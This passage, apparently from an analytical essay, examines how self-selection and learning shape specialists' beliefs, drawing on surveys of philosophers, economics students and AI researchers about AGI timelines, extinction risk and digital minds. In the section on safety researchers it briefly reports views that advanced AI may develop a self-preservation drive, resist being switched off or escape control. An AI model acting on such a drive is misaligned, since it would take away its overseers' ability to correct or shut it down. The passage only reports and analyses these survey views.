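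The statement was also easy to accept. Nearly nine in ten outsiders agreed with it, and when beliefs vary that little, selection can have little effect. Astrobiologists were less united on harder statements. Only 67.4% thought it likely that organisms much larger and more complex than bacteria exist elsewhere, and 58.2% thought so of beings at least as intelligent as humans. Nobody asked the other scientists about these statements, so we don't know whether the two groups would have differed.

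Astrobiologists and outsiders could have equal averages even if there was a selection effect, because optimists may have entered the field and become more cautious as they learned the chemistry. To rule this out, somebody would have to ask astrobiologists what they thought before they started.

Agreement between specialists and outsiders is also weak evidence when both groups have little information. Vickers and colleagues think their results justify moderate but not high confidence that extraterrestrial life exists, because the evidence behind the consensus is limited. One reviewer objected that there was effectively no evidence. Vickers and colleagues replied that indirect evidence counts too, and that four people at an astrobiology centre in Edinburgh had scored the evidence at 7 out of 10 after twenty minutes of discussion. Astrobiologists may, however, be inclined to rate this evidence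 favourably.

### Belief before and after entry

De Cruz did ask specialists about their past. From the answers one can work out roughly what the philosophers of religion in the survey believed before their views changed. The 85 theists included 11 former atheists and agnostics, while the 33 atheists and agnostics included 12 former believers. (The other 21 respondents gave no clear belief or held one that fitted neither group.)

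| | Theist now | Atheist or agnostic now | Total before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theist before | 74 | 12 | 86 |
| Atheist or agnostic before | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Total now | 85 | 33 | 118 |

Of the 118, 86 were theists before and 85 are now. Twenty-three people switched, in nearly equal numbers each way. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the large theist majority was there from the start and that the net effect of learning is close to zero.

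De Cruz noted an asymmetry in these figures. More than a third of the current nonbelievers (12 of 33) used to believe, whereas only 13% of the current theists (11 of 85) used to be nonbelievers, a statistically significant difference. De Cruz's explanation is that the field attracts people who find religion important, most of whom will have had a religious upbringing, and that lifelong atheists seldom take an interest. That seems right about who enters the field, but the figures do not support the conclusion that studying the philosophy of religion tends to destroy belief.

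Of the 86 people who started as theists, 12 (14%) lost their belief, while 11 of the 32 who started as nonbelievers (34%) gained it. Nonbelievers were therefore more than twice as likely to convert as theists, and this difference is also unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 0.02 on the same test that De Cruz used). The two comparisons point in opposite directions because theists outnumber nonbelievers, so a similar number of converts is a much larger share of the nonbelievers.

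This calculation does not show that the arguments favour theism. Atheists who choose to spend a career on the existence of God are unusual, and may already have been close to believing. The calculation has several other weaknesses, some of them serious.

The survey relies on memory. Respondents, who were in their forties on average, were describing what they had believed in their teens and twenties, and converts may remember their earlier doubts or certainty in a way that makes a better story. The respondents were also volunteers, recruited through a mailing list and two philosophy blogs.

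The survey omits people who left the field, so it undercounts deconversions if believers who lose their faith tend to drop the subject. If 27 further theists had lost their belief and left, and nobody else had left, then 39 of 113 theists would have deconverted, and the two rates would be equal at about 34%. Those 27 would be more than twice the 12 who deconverted and stayed. That isn't out of the question, since Kraay mentions a prominent philosopher who abandoned the field a few years earlier. But Kraay also describes ordinary reasons for leaving. Jobs in the philosophy of religion are scarce, and advisers routinely tell graduate students to play down their interest in it or give it up.

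Many of the changes also happened before the person specialised, so they don't count as learning by specialists. Someone who lost their faith as an undergraduate and then chose to specialise entered the field as an atheist, and should be counted among the 32, not the 86. Reclassifying such people would lower the number of theists at entry and make the net effect of later study look slightly more favourable to belief.

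Finally, the table has no column for outsiders. Measuring the selection shift would require comparing the entrants with philosophy students in general around the time they choose a specialism, and nobody knows how many of those students were theists. If many were, and those who went into other areas lost their faith while future philosophers of religion kept theirs, then changes among the outsiders account for some of today's gap.

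### The same philosophers eleven years later

Researchers rely less on respondents' memories when they question the same people twice. Some of the philosophers who answered the PhilPapers Survey in 2009 answered again in 2020, and their views as a group had barely changed. The share of theists went from 10.1% to 10.7%, and the share of one-boxers from 23.1% to 21.7%. One of the larger changes was in the share who thought that a bystander should divert a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, which fell from 74.8% to 67.4%. The organisers found swings of under two percentage points on most questions, and thought this tended to confirm the common impression that philosophers rarely change their minds.

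These are net changes, so they could hide many changes of opinion that cancelled out. The 23 conversions in De Cruz's survey would have appeared here as a change of less than one percentage point. The figures also miss most of any effect of graduate school, because everyone in the comparison already worked in a philosophy department in 2009. And they combine all specialisms, so they do not show whether decision theorists changed their minds about decision theory.

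The 2009 and 2020 surveys of philosophers show that a profession's overall views can move differently from those of its individual members. In a comparable set of leading departments, the share of philosophers who accept a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not depend on experience) rose from 71.1% in 2009 to 74.8% in 2020. Among the people who answered both times, it fell from 73.9% to 71.5%. The rise must have come from people joining and leaving, or from changes in who replied. The organisers found that views which gained more ground in departments than among individuals tended to be popular with younger philosophers. Attributing the rise to eleven more years of thinking about the question would therefore get the direction of the learning effect wrong.

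### Economics students

Students choose economics before they have been taught much of it, so researchers can observe selection and training separately. Most of the studies concern selfishness rather than belief. Economics students often behave more selfishly than others in experiments, and researchers want to know whether selfish people are more likely to choose economics or whether studying it makes people more selfish.

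Carter and Irons (1991), in *Are Economists Different, and If So, Why?*, revisited an experiment by Marwell and Ames in which economics graduate students were more likely than other groups to free-ride, that is, to benefit from a shared fund without paying their part. Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993) point out a flaw in that comparison: economics graduate students are nearly always mostly men, the comparison groups had equal numbers of men and women, and men tend to cooperate less in such experiments. A gap between two groups can come from any characteristic that affects who enters a field, including some unrelated to its subject.

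Carter and Irons used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Economics students offered less than others and were willing to accept less, but this difference already existed when they began their studies. *Are economists selfish*, Stand-Up Economist's review of this literature, quotes Carter and Irons's conclusion that economists are "born, not made".

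*Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?* (Frey and Meier, 2003) examined real donations because students might treat a laboratory game as a test of whether they have understood the theory. Every semester, students at the University of Zurich had to choose whether to add a few francs to their fees for either of two funds, one offering cheap loans to needy students and the other supporting foreign students. The records covered 28,586 students and 96,783 decisions over five semesters. Economics students gave to at least one fund 61.8% of the time, compared with 68.7% for other students.

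Before their first lecture, 68.0% of new economics students gave, compared with 72.8% of other new students. University teaching could not have caused this gap of about 5 points. Among students in the main part of their degree, who had passed an examination after about two years, the figures were 56.1% and 69.9%. The gap was now about 14 points, and the increase looks very much like the effect of training.

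In *Selfish and Indoctrinated Economists?*, Frey and Meier (2005) found no sign that economics teaching reduced giving when they compared students only with themselves at earlier stages, which removes any fixed difference between people. Comparing older students with younger ones does not remove those differences, because many students fail the examination and leave. Those who pass must choose between business economics and political economics, which most universities simply call economics. In the main part of the degree, 66.0% of the political economists gave, compared with 54.2% of the far more numerous business students. The groups already differed before they chose, when future political economists had given 73% of the time and future business students 61%.

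They add that indoctrination should be strongest among doctoral students, who have absorbed the most theory, but economics doctoral students gave about as often as those in other subjects (61.3% against 60.6%). Medical and veterinary students also became less generous during their degrees, by more than economics students did, and economic theory is not a plausible cause of their decline.

One of their estimates fits the argument less well. After the first semester, other students became more willing to give, while economics students did not. This could be an early effect of training, though it would be odd for one semester to have an effect that the following years did not. Students from high schools that specialised in economics also gave less, by about 4 percentage points. Those schools may have attracted less generous pupils, or their teaching may have made pupils less generous, so behaviour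 before the first university lecture may already reflect some training in economics.

For forecasting, it matters more whether the same holds for beliefs than for preferences such as selfishness. Espín, Correa and Ruiz-Villaverde (2022), in *Economics students*, measured both in a survey of 600 students at the University of Granada. First-year students of economics and business were already less likely than others to say that other people having less money than they did worried them more than their own money, and the difference was about the same in later years. Espín and colleagues also asked whether fewer people would be willing to work if unemployment benefits rose. First-year economics students answered like other students, but those in the second year and above were much more likely than other students to agree. Espín and colleagues conclude that students select themselves by their preferences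 and that their training changes their beliefs.

This could explain why the earlier studies conflict. Frank and colleagues concluded that economics training makes people less cooperative. Espín and colleagues note that researchers who report an effect of training have mostly used games in which a player has to guess what others will do. Students who have learned to expect selfishness from others will protect themselves in such a game without having become more selfish, whereas donating seven francs doesn't require them to guess what others will do.

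The Granada survey compared first-year students with different people in later years, so dropouts could have produced its result, just as they helped to widen the gap in Zurich. Randomised experiments avoid this problem. In *The Rapid Evolution of Homo Economicus* (2016), researchers gave brief economics lessons to randomly chosen participants and found that exposure to the standard assumption of self-interest made people behave more selfishly in several games. Participants who had already studied economics were more selfish to begin with, whether through selection or past training, and the lesson affected them at least as much as the others. It is unclear whether the effect of such a short lesson would last even a week.

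Outsiders' opinions can also change as they study. Goossens and Méon (2015) asked first-year and final-year students in several disciplines whether market transactions benefit both sides. Economics and business students were more inclined to think so from the start, and the gap was wider by the final year. Part of the increase came from economics students agreeing more, and part from other students, especially in psychology, agreeing less. Treating the other students as a fixed baseline would have attributed the whole increase to economics. The economics students' opinions were also more alike at the end of their studies, which the simple entry model does not predict because it assumes that study moves everyone by the same amount. Shared evidence, shared textbooks or the departure of those who disagreed could explain this.

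Training also does not always make beliefs more accurate. Espín and colleagues point out that introductory courses teach the claim about unemployment benefits as the standard account, but that more advanced research makes the answer much more complicated. On a question where the textbook is wrong or too simple, an outsider who subtracted the effect of self-selection and trusted the remaining difference would repeat the textbook's error.

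### When gaps are large

Very large gaps between specialists and outsiders, like the one over theism, seem to arise only when people care about the answer before they study the question. In De Cruz's survey, 44% of the philosophers of religion had come to the subject at least partly because of a religious upbringing or identity. Twenty of the 139 said that their religion took precedence over their philosophy, and nine said the reverse. One wrote that if philosophy contradicted the plain reading of scripture, they would "redo my sums". People like this have a strong reason to enter the field and are unlikely to change their minds once there, so a large initial selection shift persists. Many people also have a personal stake in questions about gender and race, where the PhilPapers Survey found some of the next largest gaps.

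A personal stake is not enough to produce a large gap between specialists and outsiders, however. Many people organize their lives around whether it is wrong to eat meat, yet 40.6% of applied ethicists and 55.1% of other philosophers think it is permissible to eat meat and other animal products, an odds ratio of only 0.56. The gap also seems to depend on whether the field's work makes sense to someone who rejects the answer. An atheist can study arguments for the existence of God but has little reason to write about how the Trinity is possible. By contrast, people have equally good reasons to study the mind whether or not they think it is physical. Philosophers are badly divided over physicalism, but the odds ratio between philosophers of mind and other philosophers is only 1.3.

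That example also suggests that a lack of decisive evidence does not create a gap by itself. Philosophers of mind have no more decisive evidence than philosophers of religion, and astrobiologists have never observed life from beyond Earth. Without such evidence, beliefs can stay far apart and an initial difference can last a whole career. In the entry model the selection shift is βσ², so a large shift requires both a strong effect of belief on who enters (β) and a wide spread of beliefs (σ²). Philosophy of religion has both. Philosophy of mind has a wide spread, but belief has little effect on who enters. Astrobiology has little of either, at least for the mildest of the three statements.

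De Cruz thinks the make-up of a field does more harm in another way, by limiting which answers its members consider. The survey included 80 Christians, four Jews and one Muslim, and most published work deals with Christianity, a generic theism or atheism. De Cruz compares this to choosing among three answers to a puzzle in a book, then finding out that somebody has torn out pages listing another 27. However carefully the reader chose, they should now be less confident. Moving the field's average towards atheism would not help, because the missing answers are not on a scale from theism to atheism.

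If the pattern in these fields holds for AI, machine-learning researchers should show a fairly small selection shift on the timing of transformative AI, since most of them could have chosen their work for unrelated reasons. Researchers on AI safety and digital minds are closer to the philosophers of religion. Much of their work matters only if a disputed claim is true, and many of them care a great deal about that claim. Forecasts about digital minds may also never be checked against an outcome.

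## Surveys on the arrival and risks of transformative AI

*Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, is an early attempt to measure self-selection among AI forecasters. It argues that people's views on when human-level AI will arrive depend partly on what they know about AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism. Optimists are more likely to go into AI, and the most optimistic of them are more likely to work on AGI. AI researchers should therefore give earlier dates than equally well-informed people picked at random, and AGI researchers should give the earliest dates.

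To check this, AI Impacts compared predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit working on AI safety. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. People who were neither AI researchers nor futurists gave dates several decades later still. The samples were small, with 13 statements since 2000 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from everyone else. Futurists gave slightly earlier dates than AGI researchers, so people evidently did not need technical knowledge to predict an early date.

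AI Impacts took the two-decade gap between the two groups' forecasts as an upper limit on the selection bias between them. Wishful thinking, underestimating how long projects take and real knowledge could all have made the AGI researchers' dates earlier, while few things seemed likely to make them later. If every cause made the dates earlier, selection can account for at most the whole gap.

That step fails if learning shifts forecasts in the opposite direction from selection, and AI Impacts itself allowed that "expertise could go either way". A selection bias of 35 years and an opposing learning effect of 15 years would also produce a gap of 20 years. Comparing two groups also misses any bias they share. If everyone who builds software underestimates how long it takes, AGI researchers and other AI researchers will both give dates that are too early, and the gap between their forecasts will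 not include this error.

AI Impacts made a better case for assigning most of the bias to the smaller group. As in the entry model, a large population's average forecast hardly changes when a few people leave to join a field. The bias also matters more if specialists supply most of the forecasts. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80% targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers specifically.

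### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom put the same questions to four groups in 2012 and 2013, so the groups' answers can be compared more directly. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, defined HLMI as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, a lower bar than the one Grace and colleagues later used. The last column of the table gives the average chance that HLMI, once it exists, leads to an existential catastrophe.

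| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Mean chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek association of AI researchers | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 6% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 8% |

The AGI group's date was ten years earlier than that of the most-cited authors, half the gap that AI Impacts found. The groups differed more about the danger. People at the philosophy conference, many of them critical of grand claims about AI, expected HLMI almost as late as the technical researchers did but thought catastrophe more than twice as likely. A field may therefore select for people who expect HLMI early without selecting for people who think the risk is high, or the reverse.

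Response rates were highest among people with some connection to the organisers. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the AGI meetings. The most-cited authors mostly did not know them, and learned from the invitation that the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. AGI researchers supplied 72 of the 170 answers, and their median, 2040, was also the median for the whole sample. The medians also leave out anyone who answered "never". Only seven people gave that answer for a 50% chance of HLMI, but 28 did for a 90% chance, so the published 90% median of 2075 is too early to summarise everyone who replied.

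Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, called the questionnaire a waste of time. To find out whether other nonrespondents shared such doubts, Müller and Bostrom randomly picked 28 of them, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two most-cited authors expected HLMI much sooner than their group's median. The person from the philosophy conference gave a 50% date decades later than that group's median but somewhat earlier than its mean, which a few very distant dates had pulled up. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the concern that nonrespondents expected HLMI later, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

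Three replies are too few to settle the question, especially since the 25 people who did not reply may well have had the strongest objections. When fewer than half of a group reply, their answers alone place no limit on the group's median, because the rest could hold any view. Only the AGI group had a response rate above half.

Earlier polls, which Müller and Bostrom also report, show how much forecasts depend on which conference's attendees are polled. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 81% of the 123 people who voted thought machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do so. In 2009, 21 participants at an AGI conference gave 2045 as the date by which a machine would have an even chance of doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The questions differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap between the answers.

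### Surveys of published researchers

AI Impacts later ran surveys that did not recruit at meetings. The first edition was in 2016. Its researchers invited everyone they could contact who had recently published at leading AI venues, using two venues in 2022 and six in 2023. Grace also ran a 2024 edition, but its results had not appeared when Grace described the methods in October 2025. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 edition as the latest large survey of experts.

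AI Impacts invited around 20,000 researchers to its 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI and offered $50 for taking part. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. About 15%, or 2,778 people, answered at least one question. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047, compared with 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2061 in the 2016 survey.

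Forecasts depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Grace and colleagues asked a random subset of respondents when machines would be able to do all occupations, instead of all tasks, better and more cheaply than people. That moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2116, although an occupation is arguably just a bundle of tasks. Among people who answered about tasks, those who named a year for each probability reached 50% in 17 years, and those who named a probability for each year reached it in 34. Self-selection cannot explain these differences, because respondents were assigned a wording at random. The difference between tasks and occupations is more than three times the gap that AI Impacts had found between AGI researchers and their colleagues. A comparison of specialists with outsiders who answered a slightly different question could therefore be wrong by decades.

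Wording had less effect on the answers about risk. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the mean was 16.2%. When the question specified that people would lose control of advanced AI, the median rose to 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the more specific question should have received the lower answer.

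Critics have objected that too few people replied, that many respondents skipped the questions about extinction, and that worried researchers were the most likely to take part. Grace answers that a response rate of about 10% is normal for surveys with so many invitations, and that a comparable survey of AI researchers had a rate of 4%. Many respondents didn't answer the extinction questions because each person saw only a random selection of the questions. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

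Grace has several replies to the charge that worried researchers inflated the estimates. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so the questions about extinction did not drive many people away. In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and response rates stayed much the same. The strongest reply is that respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have taken the survey because they were worried about extinction.

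This last reply deals with enthusiasts but not with people like Dreyfus. Someone who considers the whole subject silly has probably given it little thought, and may have deleted the invitation. From Grace's figures, more than four in five of the people invited never looked at a question, so the low dropout rate does not apply to them. In 2024 Grace gave tens of thousands of nonrespondents a link for explaining why they had declined, and twelve used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down, or more attention to long-term risks and less to present ones.

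The entry model can roughly estimate how much response bias would change the result, if we treat replying to a survey like entering a field. The middle half of the answers about extinction spanned 19 percentage points, which fits a range from 1% to 20% and implies a σ of about 2.4 in log-odds. If researchers who put the risk at 20% were two and a half times as likely to reply as those who put it at 1%, a true median of 1% would appear as 5%. A difference that large seems unlikely because the invitation didn't mention risk. But if the researchers who put the risk at 20% were only one and a half times as likely to reply, the true median would be 2.5%, half the published figure. Women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate, so response rates can differ by about that much, at least between demographic groups.

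Not all known differences in response rates bias the results towards earlier HLMI and higher risk. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply, but they expected HLMI 11 years sooner than the others and gave higher odds of extinction or disempowerment. Giving their answers more weight would make the forecast dates earlier and the risk estimates higher.

### Why more thought goes with higher odds

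Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave odds of extinction or disempowerment that Grace describes as similar to and somewhat higher than those of people who had thought less. This could be due to learning, if researchers find the arguments stronger once they work through them, or to selection, if those who already feel uneasy about AI read more about its dangers.

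Nonresponse may also contribute. AI safety researchers are probably more eager than others to take part, and Grace reports that a few people wrote in to check that safety-minded colleagues had been invited. These researchers raise the average among respondents who have thought a great deal about the subject, and there is no equally eager group among those who have hardly thought about it.

Grace uses the learning explanation to answer another objection, that people who write 5% may mean something far smaller. In one experiment, college graduates gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when they were shown examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace replies that if people's considered estimates were so tiny, those who had thought hardest about the subject should give estimates closer to those figures, but they don't.

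Selection could hide such a fall if the fall were modest. Researchers who thought hard about the subject might have started at 15% and come down to 8%, still above colleagues who had stayed at 5% without looking into it. Hiding a fall to one in a million would take an implausible amount of selection, so Grace's reply answers the extreme version of the objection but does not show that thinking about AI makes researchers more worried.

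The difference is small compared with the gap over theism among philosophers. This is consistent with belief having little effect on who goes into machine learning. But the effects of selection and learning could also have nearly cancelled each other out, and nobody asked these respondents what they believed before they began thinking about the subject.

### Safety researchers and other AI researchers

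Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* looks more closely at what separates worried researchers from the rest. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) replied. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the average ratings for six of the statements.

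| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
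| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that matters morally | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |

Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that there were only seven of them. Replacing one person could have moved any of these averages by as much as half a point. The gaps on turning AIs off and on catastrophic risk are too large for such a change to remove, but the smaller ones may not be.

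Field found that the answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future AIs would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off and that others overstate the risks. The rest saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Field counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, which is fairly weak, so many respondents probably held a mixture of the two views.

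When beliefs are correlated, a field that selects for people who hold one of them will also have more people who hold the others. This may explain why support for capital punishment is more common among philosophers of religion. It could also explain why safety researchers are more willing to think that AIs may have morally important welfare, since their work on keeping AI under control does not involve studying what it feels.

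Field also asked how well respondents knew certain ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. A third knew as little about the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend. The least worried respondents knew these ideas least well, and Field suggests that explaining the basics would be a good start in persuading them.

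That advice assumes that knowing the concepts causes the worry. But the terms come from the safety literature, which people who already thought safety important are most likely to have read. The safety researchers also knew slightly less than the others about standard machine learning, and a sceptic could equally argue that understanding these systems better would make them less worried.

### People who came because of the risk

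Two surveys in 2026 covered people who had gathered specifically to discuss the dangers of AI. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of an event at Harvard University, using a version of Grace and colleagues' question about extinction. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, and the mean was 50.5%. If the median is taken as 50%, the middle of that range, the audience's odds of extinction were 19 times those given by the median researcher in 2023.

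Most people who attend a public event on AI risk are not specialists and have only decided to spend part of a day on the subject. Yet the audience surveyed in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave far higher estimates of the risk than people who build AI for a living. The paper lists the self-selected sample as one likely cause, along with a slightly altered question, ranges in place of exact numbers, and more than two years of progress in AI since the earlier survey. The audience may also have read a lot about the risk beforehand. Still, people can clearly hold a high estimate of the risk before they study it professionally, and some of this audience will presumably go on to careers in AI safety.

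*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers people who already have careers in AI safety. Fifty-nine people due to attend the 2026 Summit on Existential Security agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the median year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033. A commenter pointed out that AI ethics researchers, many of whom doubt that extinction is the right thing to worry about, would be unlikely to attend a summit with that name. The person who replied agreed that the survey understated how much opinions vary.

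The leaders' median is half that of the Harvard audience, but the two groups could have differed from the start, and the leaders were answering only about this century. The difference therefore doesn't establish that long study reduces worry.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) allows a better comparison, because the Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to specialists and outsiders. The panel began in June 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. It also has 60 superforecasters (generalists with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments) and 1,400 members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned the title by forecasting geopolitics, so they did not choose AI as their field.

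Panel members have also selected themselves by their willingness to keep answering surveys. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and people who find AI forecasting pointless are unlikely to do that month after month. The public group consists largely of people who had been especially engaged in previous research. The institute reweights their answers to match the population of the United States, but demographic weighting does not correct for their unusual engagement.

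The table gives the median forecasts from two spring 2026 surveys, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* and *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The institute did not report public medians for the two AGI questions.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists | 80% | 80% | – |
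| Year in which they will agree, if they do | 2050 | 2047 | – |
| Year in which AI completes 8-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters give much earlier dates than the public, and the superforecasters' dates are slightly earlier than the experts'. This weakens the claim that AI specialists give early dates because optimists go into AI, since the superforecasters did not go into AI. Whatever leads the superforecasters to give earlier dates than the public, such as closer attention to the news or more practice with trends, may also explain much of the gap between the experts and the public.

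The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports that experts and superforecasters seldom differed in the first three surveys, but when they did, the experts usually expected more progress. There were no systematic differences between the kinds of expert. If an early attraction to AI were the main influence on these forecasts, computer scientists and people in the industry would probably have expected more progress than economists.

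Unlike the other surveys, the panel also follows the same people over time. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, members forecast how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a ten-level scale of technologies, where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among those who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap between experts and superforecasters roughly halved in nine months because the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts'.

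The superforecasters' move toward the experts looks like outsiders learning what the specialists already knew. If the experts' 2025 figure had been higher only because of the kind of person who studies AI, there would be no particular reason to expect nine months of news to bring the superforecasters closer to it. But the superforecasters may also have deferred to the experts' published forecasts, in which case the convergence is little evidence of who was right. The public's forecasts barely changed, so the gap between the public and the experts grew.

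Some of LEAP's questions are open to dispute. One asked members to predict what share of the panel would eventually choose each of several descriptions of AI in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute first presented the average answer for the "rapid" description, 23%, as though it were the probability of rapid progress, but corrected the wording after critics on an online forum pointed out the difference. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also objects that even the "slow" description includes contested advances, such as robots that can do ordinary housework. Panellists who expected less progress than that had no description to choose, so the answers may understate how much the most sceptical members differ from the rest.

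### Which way the gaps run on risk

In the LEAP table, the superforecasters gave the highest chance of a serious accident or attack, followed by the experts and then the public, the same order as for timing. The experts' 62% and the public's 35% are 1.1 apart in log-odds, close to the gap in the worked example of the entry model. Part of the difference between the experts and the public may come from their difference on timing, since people who expect more capable AI sooner will also expect it to have more chances to do damage.

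The order may change for larger disasters. In the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters gave much lower odds of an AI catastrophe than specialists did. LEAP's experts have since forecast the chance that, by 2100, AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. Their median forecast is 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly. The Forecasting Research Institute gives no medians for superforecasters or the public on this question, so the results do not show whether the gap between superforecasters and specialists has closed.

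Specialists are also more hopeful than the public about AI as a whole. In the spring 2026 survey, 57.5% of the experts, 69.8% of the superforecasters and 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The superforecasters were the most confident both that AI would do good and that it would cause at least one major disaster. Similarly, in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 64% of researchers gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

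People who build AI share this hopefulness. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) found that 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public had favourable views of AI's long-term impact. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, the figures were 56% of experts and 17% of the public. Although both Pew figures are much higher, the specialists' odds of a favourable view were about four times the public's in the first survey and six times in the second. Specialists may have learned about AI's benefits through their work, but the gap may also reflect self-selection, since few people who dislike a technology set out to build it.

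Self-selection probably biases specialists' estimates of risk in different directions. Those who join AI companies are likely to have started out hopeful, and those who join safety organisations to have started out worried. Both groups have reason to favour earlier dates, because neither career makes much sense to someone who thinks powerful AI is centuries off. Averaging the two groups' estimates might therefore cancel some of the bias about risk, but not the bias about timing.

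Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI professionals, superforecasters and the public how AI would affect the American economy. They sent roughly 2,200 invitations, counting duplicates, to staff at AI companies and ended up with 27 participants. They found that most of the disagreement among their experts was about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less was about how fast AI would progress. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a survey that asks only when capable machines will arrive omits the larger part of the dispute, and AI researchers have no special training in that part.

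## Surveys on AI consciousness

There are too few specialists on AI consciousness to sample at random, so researchers who want their forecasts have to seek them out. In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad recruited their 67 participants through research groups on digital minds, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations, and professional contacts. They also wrote to people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare. The median participant took 68 minutes to finish, which would put off most people who think the subject is frivolous.

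Caviola and Saad warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. They trust the participants' reasons more than their numerical estimates, and advise readers to also consult the survey by Dreksler and colleagues, which had a larger and more representative sample of AI researchers. Comparing the two surveys gives a rough idea of how much recruitment affected the results.

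### What the invited experts expect

The median participant in the 2025 survey gave a 90% chance that digital minds are possible in principle, and the most common answer was 100%. The median chance that anyone will ever create one was 73%, and eight of the 66 people who answered put it below 50%. The median chance of one being created was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

These estimates depend partly on how likely participants thought it was that a catastrophe would stop anyone from building a conscious machine. They mentioned this obstacle more often than any other. Communities concerned with AI safety attract both people who expect such a catastrophe and people who take digital minds seriously, so recruiting from them could lower or raise the estimates for late in the century.

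Many participants thought digital minds were possible because what matters about a brain seems to be how it functions, and a computer could function in the same way. Some used the gradual replacement argument. If surgeons replaced a person's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that did exactly the same job, the person would go on thinking and talking as before, and it would be strange if their experience faded while nothing else changed. Sceptics replied that experience may need a biological brain, and that computational functionalism is probably false. These are mostly published arguments that any philosopher of mind can assess, so the specialists have little evidence that outsiders lack.

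The table gives each group's median for 2040, with its members' average guess at that median.

| Group | Participants | Median chance of digital minds by 2040 | Group's guess at its own median |
|---|---|---|---|
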